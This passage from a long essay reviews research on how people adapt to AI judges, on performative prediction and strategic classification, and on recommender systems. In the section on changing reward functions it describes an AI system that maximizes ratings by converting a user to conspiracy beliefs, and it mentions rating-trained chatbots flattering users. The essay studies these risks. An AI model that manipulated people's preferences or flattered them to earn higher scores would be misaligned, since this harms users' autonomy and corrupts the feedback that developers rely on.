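Henry Farrell thinks Scott's readers underrate simplification, but he is more worried about simplification by machine learning. He and the sociologist Marion Fourcade call it *high-tech modernism*, after Scott's high modernism. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), they accept the hopeful writers' main premise, that machine learning strips away much less information than the old bureaucracies did. Their objection is about what people can do in response.

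Like a patient who can look up her diagnosis, somebody who knows how an official has classified her can fight back, and sometimes the officials then change the category. Farrell and Fourcade think machine learning replaces this with a closed loop. The system assigns people to groups, observes how they react and reassigns them, and nobody has to be told that there was a group. (It does correct itself, but toward whatever goal the company set.)

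They illustrate this with American credit. Until the 1970s lenders openly used sex, race and marital status, and refused loans to whole neighborhoods, most of them poor and Black. Anyone who looked at a map could see this practice, known as redlining. After the law forbade such categories, lenders turned to individual scores, which are harder to fight collectively because each person has a different one. Some lenders now use signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. A woman who lost a loan partly for that reason would be unlikely to guess it, and even less likely to organize with others who were refused for the same reason.

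The example also shows that visibility can achieve little on its own. Redlining was visible on maps and still lasted for decades, and Farrell and Fourcade accept that the old bureaucracies often ignored complaints, especially from marginalized groups. A careful borrower on a redlined street might well prefer a score she can't inspect to a map that rules her out. Their argument shows that people lose a category they can name when they complain, even when the new system treats more of them correctly, but it doesn't establish that they were better off under the old one.

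A language model can write a fluent explanation of any refusal, but the applicant can't tell whether the explanation describes what produced the decision.

Suppose Dolores's agency scraps its form and records her visits instead. The notes now include the walk to the mailbox and the chewing. The agency also has an hour of Mr. Pruitt talking about his wife, and perhaps about his daughter. Some months later, a model reads the notes and recommends fewer hours of care. Under the old form, his daughter could at least have pointed to "bathing, refused" and said that the label was unfair. Now she doesn't know which remark counted against him, or whether it would have counted before the vendor's last update.

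The agency could avoid most of this by letting Dolores dictate a few sentences, having the software fill in the fields, showing Mr. Pruitt the result, deleting the audio, and setting his hours by a published rule. He would be free of the form and still have something definite to contest. But the agency would have to keep maintaining categories, and it would give up whatever else it might have learned from the recordings, which cost little to store.

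## Do people change themselves when a machine judges them?

Mr. Pruitt might describe his morning differently if he knew a model would read the transcript and recommend how many hours of care he should get. He might leave out his wife's birthday and mention his blood pressure. The agency would then have a longer record of him, but he would have tailored part of it to what he thought would lead to a favorable recommendation.

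The best evidence that people change how they present themselves to a machine comes from hiring and college admissions. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. It finds that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believe an AI, rather than a person, is judging them. The paper calls this the *AI assessment effect*.

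People also adjust to human judges. Hardly anyone tells a recruiter that they dislike teamwork, for example. So the experiments have to show that people change more when a machine judges them than when a human does, or that they change in a different direction.

### More analytical for the algorithm

Goergen and colleagues first tested the idea by advertising a real event-planning job on Upwork, a freelancing site. The ad had two versions, which differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess the applications. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across 278 usable applications, the average rating was 4.41 for the AI version and 4.02 for the human one.

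This is weak evidence by itself. The site did not allow proper random assignment, so the researchers invited freelancers in alternating batches. Fewer than one in five invited freelancers applied, and people who are happy to apply to an AI may be more analytical to begin with.

A controlled experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to an invented college, Horizon University, and told them at random that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. The researchers did not name the task, so it could not suggest the right approach. On 7-point scales, people facing the AI averaged 6.00 for an analytical approach and 4.20 for an intuitive one, while people facing a human averaged 5.59 and 4.82.

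Psychologists usually measure such a gap with *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *d* was 0.44 for the analytical scale and −0.43 for the intuitive one. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, 0.44 means that a random person from the AI group outscores a random person from the human group about 62 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. In a sample of 1,166 Americans chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, *d* was 0.30, or about 58 times in 100. The effect is modest, and many people facing an AI still describe themselves as more intuitive than many people facing a human.

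The researchers also used the American sample to look at who adapts most. Knowing more about AI, using it more and liking it more made no clear difference. The effect was stronger in younger people, and the researchers could not detect it in those over about 62. But they checked more than a dozen traits, and with that many comparisons one will often look important by chance.

### The same people, two judges

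The most informative of the twelve studies added a group with no judge and then switched the judges. In it, 1,138 people completed two surveys at least four days apart. In the first survey, people described how they approach tasks, with an AI judge, a human judge or no judge. Their analytical scores averaged 5.85, 5.60 and 5.42 respectively, so a human judge raised the score by 0.18 points and an AI judge by 0.43. Goergen and colleagues treat the group without a judge as an approximation of "the ground truth". That is a little generous, because people can flatter themselves in an anonymous survey too.

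About 390 people faced one kind of judge in the first survey and the other kind in the second. Their scores for being analytical averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. Scores rose among people who moved from a human to an AI and fell among those who moved the other way, which is good evidence that the judge causes the difference. It also suggests that people were changing how they presented themselves rather than who they were, since the scores fell within days of switching to a human judge.

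The researchers then asked how this might affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, then 27 percent of participants would pass in front of an AI but fail in front of a human. Press accounts have repeated this figure, but the researchers chose the cut-off themselves (others gave similar patterns), and no employer hired anyone. People also seldom answer the same questions identically four days apart, so some of the 27 percent would probably have crossed the cut-off even with the same judge both times.

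The effect on hiring depends on whether the employer uses a cut-off or ranks the applicants. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla would score 6.2, 5.8 and 5.4 with a human judge. If each gains 0.4 by adapting to an AI judge, their scores become 6.6, 6.2 and 5.8. An employer with a cut-off of 6 now accepts Ben as well as Ana, but an employer with one vacancy still picks Ana. If instead Ana doesn't adapt, Ben gains 0.4 and Carla gains 1.0, Carla ranks first with 6.4, and the employer with one vacancy hires the person who adapted most. So when employers rank applicants, the harm comes from people adapting by different amounts. Nobody yet knows much about who adapts most.

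The recruitment experiment in the Philippines is somewhat reassuring. The firm's good results suggest that if applicants distorted themselves for the AI interviewer, they did not do so enough to spoil the hiring. But they may have aimed their answers mainly at the human recruiter who would make the decision.

### What people think AI wants

Goergen and colleagues think the cause is a belief that AI gives weight to analysis and little to feelings or hunches. In the college experiment, participants rated how much their judge would prioritize analytical qualities, and the ratings averaged 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. In a statistical model, this belief accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap in how analytically people approached the task. However, people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, and someone who has just described herself as logical may then decide that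 the AI would prioritize logic.

To test the belief more directly, the researchers tried to change it. People ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves, and the researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical traits. The total is 10 if those traits take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. A place in a pool of paid research participants depended on the result, so people had something to gain.

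In the first experiment to use this task, with 1,789 people, the median total was 16 for those facing an algorithm and 18 for those facing a person. Moving one analytical trait up past two intuitive ones would produce that difference. Three further experiments, each with more than 2,300 people, added a third group:

| What the third group heard or did | Median facing an algorithm | Median facing a person | Median in the third group |
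|---|---|---|---|
| Faced an algorithm, but first wrote down how their expectations of it might be wrong | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Faced an algorithm, but first wrote down why it might be able to focus on emotions and intuitions | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Faced an AI in the early stages and a human for the final decision | 18 | 20 | 19 |

A lower total score means a person was more analytical. People who only questioned their expectations scored about the same as they would have with a human judge. Those who had to think of a reason why the algorithm might weigh emotion were less analytical than people judged by a human.

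This supports the explanation, with two reservations. First, 144 people dropped out of the group asked to write a reason about emotions and intuitions, compared with 31 and 34 in the other groups, so those who finished may have been unusually cooperative. Second, the instruction may have changed more than people's belief about the algorithm. In a pretest, it only brought their view of the algorithm level with their view of a human judge, so if the belief were the whole cause, the two groups should have ranked their traits about equally. Perhaps people took the instruction as a tip about how to win. Even then, they were adjusting to what they thought the judge would reward, which is arguably the more important finding, because it suggests that a fashion for "warm" AI could lead people to present themselves as intuitive.

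People can also adapt to an AI that isn't there. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had just played assessment games made by a software company called Equalture. The company had not told them who or what was judging them. Most leaned toward thinking it was an algorithm, but Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, describes the company's software as free of AI. The more strongly applicants suspected an algorithm, the more they said they had adjusted their behavior. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounts for under 2 percent of the variation in reported adjustment.

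### Telling people about the machine

Laws in Illinois and New York City require employers to disclose that they use AI to assess applicants. A bare notice of this is close to what the researchers gave their participants, so it may well trigger the same effect. Someone applying to be a social worker might play down her intuition about people, even though the system may be designed to select for it.

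Not telling applicants about the AI would hardly be better. The Equalture applicants suspected an algorithm without being told, and people have good reasons to want to know what is making decisions about them. According to Rotterdam School of Management, Klesse advises employers to disclose the criteria as well as the AI, and to audit regularly for changes in how applicants behave. Goergen and colleagues interpret Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act as also supporting fuller disclosure, since it covers a system's capabilities and limitations and how it reaches decisions.

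Disclosing the criteria would replace a wrong guess with accurate information, which seems fairer to people who are bad at guessing what an AI system rewards. It would also tell everyone what to exaggerate. If an employer announces that its AI scores applicants on empathy, they will presumably overstate theirs. Whether disclosure helps probably depends on how hard the quality is to fake. An applicant can tick a box to say she is good with upset customers, but she would find it harder to fake that skill in a recorded call with one. Goergen and colleagues did not test what happens when people learn the true criteria, so this part of the case for fuller disclosure is still a guess.

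Some companies promise that a person will have the final say. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, an American Association for Physician Leadership article by the same research team, names Nvidia and Philip Morris International as examples. In the experiment with joint assessment, such a promise roughly halved the shift. The article recommends training recruiters to compensate for the rest. That sounds difficult, because a recruiter cannot tell which applicants have exaggerated how analytical they are.

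### When the machine grades the work

People's claims about themselves can be a poor guide to what they do. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied actual work instead. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told about half of the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph. The number of bonuses was fixed, so expecting a lenient grader gave workers no reason to put in less effort.

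Workers with the AI grader wrote longer captions in less time. They averaged 251 characters and 85 seconds per caption, compared with 229 characters and 94 seconds for the other workers. They also pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, compared with 10.4 percent for the others. The researchers treat pasting as a sign of outside help, including from chatbots. But the difference in pasting may depend on relatively few people. Twenty-six workers pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and by a rough calculation they produced about three quarters of all the captions with pasted text.

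Whether the captions got worse is less clear. Almog and colleagues had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption out of nine. ChatGPT gave lower marks to workers who expected an AI grader than to those who expected a human (6.05 against 6.32), but the students gave them slightly higher marks (5.07 against 4.97). The researchers conclude that quality fell, because among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the students preferred those written for a human.

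But the workers wrote longer captions *because* an AI was grading them, and both kinds of grader liked longer captions. Comparing only captions of equal length therefore leaves out part of the AI grader's effect. A client who buys the captions gets the extra detail along with any carelessness, and is no worse off by the students' standards. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that people work differently for a machine, but the evidence that they work worse is much less convincing.

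Workers with a human grader rated how happy a high score would make them at 4.41 on a 5-point scale, compared with 4.09 for workers with an AI grader. An employer might not care much about this difference. ChatGPT graded everything for $11.67 and a day's programming, while the students took an average of 54 hours each to grade and cost $6,480 in total. Many employers would accept a small loss of quality, if there is one, for savings like that.

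### Teaching a machine to be fair

A machine can also change people by learning from them. Government Technology reports that one researcher at Washington University in St. Louis used to swipe quickly past videos she didn't want, so that the app would learn to show her fewer. This gave her the idea for experiments with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find insulting.

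*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments. In the first, 213 people accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These people rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did.

The second experiment, with about 335 people, tested whether participants rejected unfair offers just to get a more generous opponent next time. The researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, so self-interest is an unlikely explanation.

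Rejecting unfair offers cost players little in these games. They received 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. The comparison is also flawed because people training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the AI was learning from them, while the control group saw no webcam. Some of the people training the AI may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched. A better control group would have seen the same webcam with a different explanation for it.

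Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The new result was that the change persisted. When the researchers invited people back and told them their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained the AI before still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues think the behavior had become a habit.

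Perhaps it had, but people were playing the same game again and may just have repeated their earlier choices. It would be more worrying, or more encouraging, if they had also become stricter about fairness in a pay negotiation or a quarrel over housework. Kool himself said the motives were unclear and the experiment might just have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

A follow-up partly supports him. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI was going to learn how to respond to offers that participants would make later. A participant who expected to make those offers had two reasons to accept low ones, money now and an AI that would be easy to exploit later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. All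 of these experiments come from one team, and no other group seems to have published a replication.

This is a problem for developers, who often treat people's choices as evidence of what those people want. An AI that learned from these players would overestimate how much money people normally give up for a fair split. People with other aims could skew an AI in other directions.

### Whether the change lasts

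De Bellis concludes from the hiring studies that "we become what we believe AI wants to see" and that people lose their humanity in the process (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, 2025). The same statement treats the long-term effect on individuality as an open question, which fits the evidence better. In the study that switched judges, people changed back within days. The ultimatum players did not change back, but they had no new judge to please in their second session.

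We can't infer much from either result about someone whom software scores every working day for ten years. Nearly all the participants were online volunteers doing short paid surveys or games, and most of the hiring studies measured how people described themselves. Nobody measured value capture, which would require people to start caring about being analytical for its own sake. The belief behind the effect, that AI only cares about logic, may also be becoming less common. Someone who talks to a chatbot about her divorce may not hold it, although in the American sample, people who used AI more in daily life adapted about as much as the rest.

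A study of lasting change could start with a large employer willing to assign staff at random to an AI reviewer, a human reviewer or no regular review for several years. The researchers would need to know what people were like beforehand, and would then have to measure them when no reviewer was involved, since otherwise they would only see more self-presentation. Questionnaires would not be enough, so the researchers could watch how people solve an unfamiliar problem. They could also ask friends or partners who did not know which reviewer a person had whether that person made decisions differently at home. Finally, they would have to stop the AI reviews for some of the staff and check whether any difference remained a year later.

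The study would have to be big. Researchers need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, and about 1,570 for a *d* of 0.1. Goergen and colleagues lost almost a quarter of their participants between two surveys only days apart, and a study lasting years would lose many more. It would also have to follow the people who quit. If intuitive people quit because they hate working for an AI reviewer, the remaining staff will be more analytical on average even if none of them has changed.

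## Can a system look reliable by making people predictable?

Institutions usually judge a predictive system by how often it is right. Suppose 100 people eat in a company cafeteria every day, and 60 choose meal A while 40 choose meal B. The software that orders the food can't distinguish the two groups, so it predicts A for everyone and is right 60 percent of the time. Then the manager redesigns the menu, with a large photograph of A on the front and B in small print on the back. Thirty of the 40 people who chose B switch to A. The software still predicts A for everyone and is now right 90 percent of the time, although it is no better at identifying each person's preferences.

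Better understanding could have produced the same score. If the menu had stayed the same and the software had learned to recognize 30 of the 40 people who want B, it would also be right 90 percent of the time. Those 30 people would then be eating B, but after the redesign they eat A. A manager who looks only at the 90 percent can't tell which happened.

The redesign may not have hurt anyone. Perhaps A is the better meal and the old menu hid it, but the accuracy figure isn't evidence of that. Mr. Pruitt's agency could likewise make its visit schedules more accurate by making the visits too short for him to walk to the mailbox.

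### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In the 1950s, three other economists replied that a published forecast can still come true. For example, forecasting that a candidate will get 50 percent of the vote might lead to her getting 54 percent, while forecasting 60 percent might lead to 58. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast in between must come true (about 56.7 percent if the relationship is a straight line).

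Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. If θ is a model, they write D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use and people have reacted to it. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on those data:

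- PR(θ) = error of θ on D(θ)

The model appears twice because it makes the predictions and also helps to produce the outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this to split the error into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its proposed replacement, then:

- PR(θ) = error of θ on D(φ) + [error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ)]

The term before the plus sign is the new model's error on people as they are now, and they call reducing it *learning*. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by people changing, and they call reducing that *steering*. If we count the new menu as part of the new system, the cafeteria's error is 40 + (10 − 40) = 10 percent, so all the improvement came from steering. If the software had instead learned to recognize the people who want B, the error would be 10 + 0 = 10 percent.

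A company that keeps retraining its model may eventually get the same model back each time. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because no other model does better on the data it produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it would itself produce. They use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. Their algebra can also describe a concern in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), that predicting a poor exam result may discourage a student from studying.

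Suppose a school has two equally large groups of students. Without any predictions, 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other would pass. Students hear the predicted pass rate for their group, and each point it is above or below 50 moves the actual rate a fifth of a point in the same direction. The school predicts 70 and 30, and the actual rates become 74 and 26. It retrains its model and predicts 74 and 26, which produces 74.8 and 25.2. The model becomes stable at 75 and 25, where its predictions match the actual rates. The weaker group's pass rate is then five points lower than it would have been without the predictions.

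Suppose the school measures error by squaring the gap between the predicted chance and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The optimal model, which has the lowest average error, then predicts pass rates of 83.3% and 16.7% for the two groups. Those predictions lead to actual pass rates of 76.7% and 23.3%, so the model is wrong about both groups. Its average error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions push each group's pass rate further from 50%, which makes individual students' results easier to predict. A school that chose the model with the lowest error would mislead its students and hold back the weaker group more than the stable model does.

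A stable model isn't necessarily safe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradicts it, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives a case where retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk. Checking predictions against outcomes more carefully may not help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while no efficient test can tell its predictions from what happened.

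A good system should sometimes look inaccurate because, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, the reason for predicting an illness is often to prevent it. If a model correctly warns that 100 patients will fall ill and doctors prevent half of those illnesses, 50 of the warnings will be recorded as false alarms.

### What a qualified person pays

People also change on purpose to get a better result. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school used this to select students, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which an institution publishes a rule and people then decide whether to change the features it uses. They do so only if the benefit of being accepted outweighs the burden of changing.

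When people game the rule, they at first become harder to predict, because the number of books no longer predicts what it did. The institution can recover by anticipating the gaming and setting a stricter rule. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues found that a classifier designed this way beat a standard one even when people gamed it only a little.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) study how this affects people who already deserved to be accepted. They define the *social burden* as the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. They illustrate it with 301,536 American credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require a 58 for a loan at the prime rate.

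Suppose such a loan is worth $1,000 to a borrower, and she can raise her score for $50 a point by opening extra accounts, which doesn't make her any more able to repay. Anyone less than 20 points short of the cutoff will then pay to reach it, so people with a true score of 39 get the loan. To keep them out, the bank raises the cutoff from 58 to 78. Now only people with a true score above 58 will pay to reach it, and the bank accepts almost exactly the people it would have accepted if nobody gamed the score.

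For example, three borrowers who would all repay might have true scores of 63, 70 and 80. They paid nothing under the old cutoff, but under the new one they have to pay $750, $400 and nothing, an average of about $383. The new cutoff restores the bank's accuracy at the expense of honest borrowers. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, the social burden rises whenever an institution does better than it would with a rule that ignores gaming.

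The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose each point costs $100 for people in another group, perhaps because they have less money or know less about how scores work. The borrower with a 70 has to pay $800. The one with a 63 would have to pay $1,500 for a loan worth $1,000, so she gives up, although she would have repaid it. In the real data, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A higher cutoff therefore costs these Black borrowers more, even if each point costs everyone the same.

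Not all of this effort is wasted. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies people who can really improve, for example by preparing for a test or gaining work experience. A borrower who raises her score by paying off debt does become a safer borrower. The model also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, which Milli and colleagues accept is unlikely. The applicants who described themselves as more analytical for an AI were only guessing at the rule, and someone who guesses wrong can make the effort and still be turned down.

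### Why satisfying preferences is not enough

In the examples so far, people changed their choices or their features, but a system might also change what they want. Suppose the cafeteria tells its software to satisfy as many diners as possible, and the software finds a way to make 30 of the 40 people who like B prefer A. It then serves A to everyone and really does satisfy 90 diners. The goal includes no penalty for changing their preferences. If an AI system can influence people's preferences, developers can't align it just by telling it to satisfy them.

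Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this precise in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual mathematical model of an AI agent scores each action with a single reward function. In their model, the score also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the agent can affect. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos and would score the one that converts him at −100. Once he believes in the conspiracies, he scores each further video at +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's scores over three or more videos will therefore convert him. Before he is converted, Bob wants the system never to show him such videos, even if he would later come to like them, but afterwards he wants it always to show them.

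The obvious remedy, going by what Bob wanted at the start, fails if he already believes in the conspiracies when he first uses the system. The system will then try to keep him that way and pull him back if he later changes his mind. Holding people to their old values isn't neutral, because values also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the generational change and sudden shifts in circumstances that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) mentions.

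Asking Bob at the end is arguably worse, since the system can then do anything to him as long as he approves afterward. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this, and that it may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out slow manipulation, but it will choose clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. Partly for that reason, YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

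Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each one either allows influence that people might well object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious goal lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with having no system, so in Bob's case the system can do nothing.

Piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves could produce the same scores as the conspiracy videos, and many parents would approve of the lessons. The scores don't contain the information needed to judge which changes are legitimate, so somebody has to make that judgment.

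Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this judgment should be central to the subject, and that developers should govern how AI systems affect the formation of preferences over time. They separate short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which makes it easier to describe a system that gives someone what he wants tonight while weakening a commitment he has held for years. They would allow changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't depend on manipulation. This test seems sensible, but a system that can change what people want may also change what they endorse on reflection.

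Asking people what they want can influence their answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures contain the same information. This matters because developers rely on human judgments at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to supervising the finished system, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*. If an AI has already influenced those judgments, developers may treat the effects of its influence as instructions from people.

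### Russell's claim about recommender systems

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked on the study of Bob, thinks something like this has already happened. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that the way for a social media algorithm to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) describes this as possible in principle but probably not happening yet.

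The incentive exists, at least in models. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a person who can change once, irreversibly. They prove that if the person would give higher scores on average after the change than any system could earn without it, a system that maximizes moment-to-moment scores and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated the process. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences toward a single spot, and a short-sighted one did so less. But the users were also simulated, and their preferences changed according to a rule the researchers chose. They write that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

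The incentive is to make people easy to satisfy, which isn't quite the same as making them predictable. A user who ignores every recommendation is predictable but earns the company nothing. Someone who clicks on almost anything is easy to satisfy but hard to predict. Russell's claim best fits people with one strong interest, who are both predictable and easy to satisfy.

The blog post's main objection is that changing people is difficult. An algorithm may gain far more by finding out what they already like, and any gain from changing them could be too small to distinguish from noise. Extreme videos may also get clicks immediately, so an algorithm could promote them without benefiting from any change in the viewer. And someone who discovers a new channel and watches all of it may have the same tastes as before and have only learned that the channel exists.

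There is good evidence that platforms can steer clicks by changing the order of results, so clicks don't depend on stable preferences alone. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, asked more than 80 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. *Performative Power* (2022) gives a smaller example from search advertising, where the top slot got about 21 percent more clicks than the average for the slot below it.

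As with the cafeteria menu, the people searching presumably wanted the same things whatever order the results appeared in. The experiment therefore shows that a platform can change people's choices, but not that it changed their preferences.

Evidence that people's tastes narrow is less direct. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models the feedback between users and recommenders, and finds that the variety of what each person consumes falls steadily as the loop continues, with every recommender and dataset tested. But people can listen to fewer kinds of music because a service offers them fewer, and still enjoy the others when they hear them.

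An experiment at Facebook complicates Russell's account of the incentive. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* reports that engagement could rise when the company counteracted its recommendations' tendency to amplify users' existing preferences. So a company may sometimes earn more by narrowing people's tastes less. A more far-sighted algorithm might find profitable kinds of influence that this one missed, so the result doesn't refute Russell, but it does mean that nobody can assume narrowing tastes is always more profitable.

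AI can change opinions when someone sets it to do so. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that language models shifted political views more than standard campaign advertisements did (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Russell's claim, however, is about influence that nobody asked for and that arises as a side effect of maximizing clicks. It also requires that people become more predictable, and a person may become harder to predict after a chatbot talks them out of their party's usual position on taxes.

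### How to measure the difference

A company that sees its system's accuracy rise usually can't tell why. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists three possibilities: the system learned about its users, the users changed, or the system taught them to behave differently. The cafeteria example shows how an experiment could separate these fairly well.

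The manager would give the new menu to a random half of the diners and keep the old one for the rest. She would score the new software on both halves. She would also keep a fixed rule, "always predict A", which can't learn anything. If this rule becomes more accurate with the new menu but not with the old one, the diners must have changed their behavior. Finally, she would bring back the old menu for everybody. The results would differ as follows:

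| Test | Software learned who wants B | New menu changed choices only | New menu changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software, diners with the old menu | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| "Always predict A", diners with the new menu | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| "Always predict A", after the old menu returns | 60% | 60% | 90% |

A real system would probably improve through both learning and steering. If the new software were right 75 percent of the time with the old menu and 90 percent with the new one, 15 of the 30 points it gained would come from learning and 15 from steering.

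The last row is the hardest to interpret. Diners who stay with A might have come to prefer it, or they might have stopped reading the menu. The manager could ask them, though their answers would depend partly on how she worded the question. She could also check what they order in other restaurants, which would help test Marichal's worry that people become predictable in general and not just on one platform.

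A platform's users have also never been free of its influence. Comparing users of a new recommender with those who keep the old one shows only how the two recommenders' effects differ, and the old one may have been changing its users for years. Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest using random recommendations to approximate how people's preferences would change without a recommender. This would be a useful baseline, but a company would lose money on every user assigned to it, and many of those users would leave.

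*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) looks instead at how hard it is for people to change their preferences. It uses a large Amazon book dataset and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to be higher when a recommender makes changing harder. This measure comes closer than accuracy to capturing what people might lose. But the paper calculates it only for users who did change, so it leaves out anyone who tried other kinds of book, kept getting recommendations for the old kind and gave up.

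Outsiders can run some of these tests, as the browser extension showed for search results. They can't easily keep thousands of people on an old recommender for a year, or see what the company's model predicted for each of them. The company can do both, but it has little reason to check whether the model's accuracy came from steering people if it earns the same money either way.

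## Is exclusion built in, or a result of how the change is made?

The Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh reduced theft without clearly excluding people, and staff could pay someone by hand when the scanner failed. In 2016 another Indian state, Jharkhand, began to require fingerprints for subsidized food and gave shopkeepers no workable way around the scanner. Many people then went without food they were entitled to. The economists who studied this agree on most of the figures but disagree about the lesson. Some blame the way the state made the change and think a more careful government could avoid the problem. Others reply that governments usually make such changes this way, so people should expect the same result next time.

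### The Jharkhand trial

India's Public Distribution System is the country's largest welfare program and costs about 1 percent of its national income. Each month, a household with a ration card can buy five kilograms of grain per member from a shop the state assigns, at 80 to 90 percent below the market price. The dealer who runs the shop could sell the same grain on the open market, so he gains when a household doesn't get its ration.

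*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports an experiment by the researchers behind the Smartcard trial. They worked with Jharkhand's government to randomize which of 132 sub-districts got fingerprint checks early (87) and which got them late (45). The sample represents 15.1 million people. The researchers compared the government's records of what it sent to each shop with what about 3,800 households said they had received.

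The reform had two phases. The first, *authentication*, began in August 2016. Someone in the household had to link the ration card to an Aadhaar number, a national identity number tied to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. They then had to scan a finger at every purchase. After three failed scans, the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message, but this didn't help people without the right phone.

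*Reconciliation* followed in July 2017. Until then, the state had sent each shop enough grain for all its customers every month, whether or not the dealer had handed out the last delivery. After that, it subtracted the grain he should still have had according to the scanner's records.

Authentication alone was unlikely to stop much theft. If 15 of the 100 households on a dealer's list don't collect their grain, the scanner shows that only 85 did. But if the state still sends grain for 100, the dealer can sell the rest as before.

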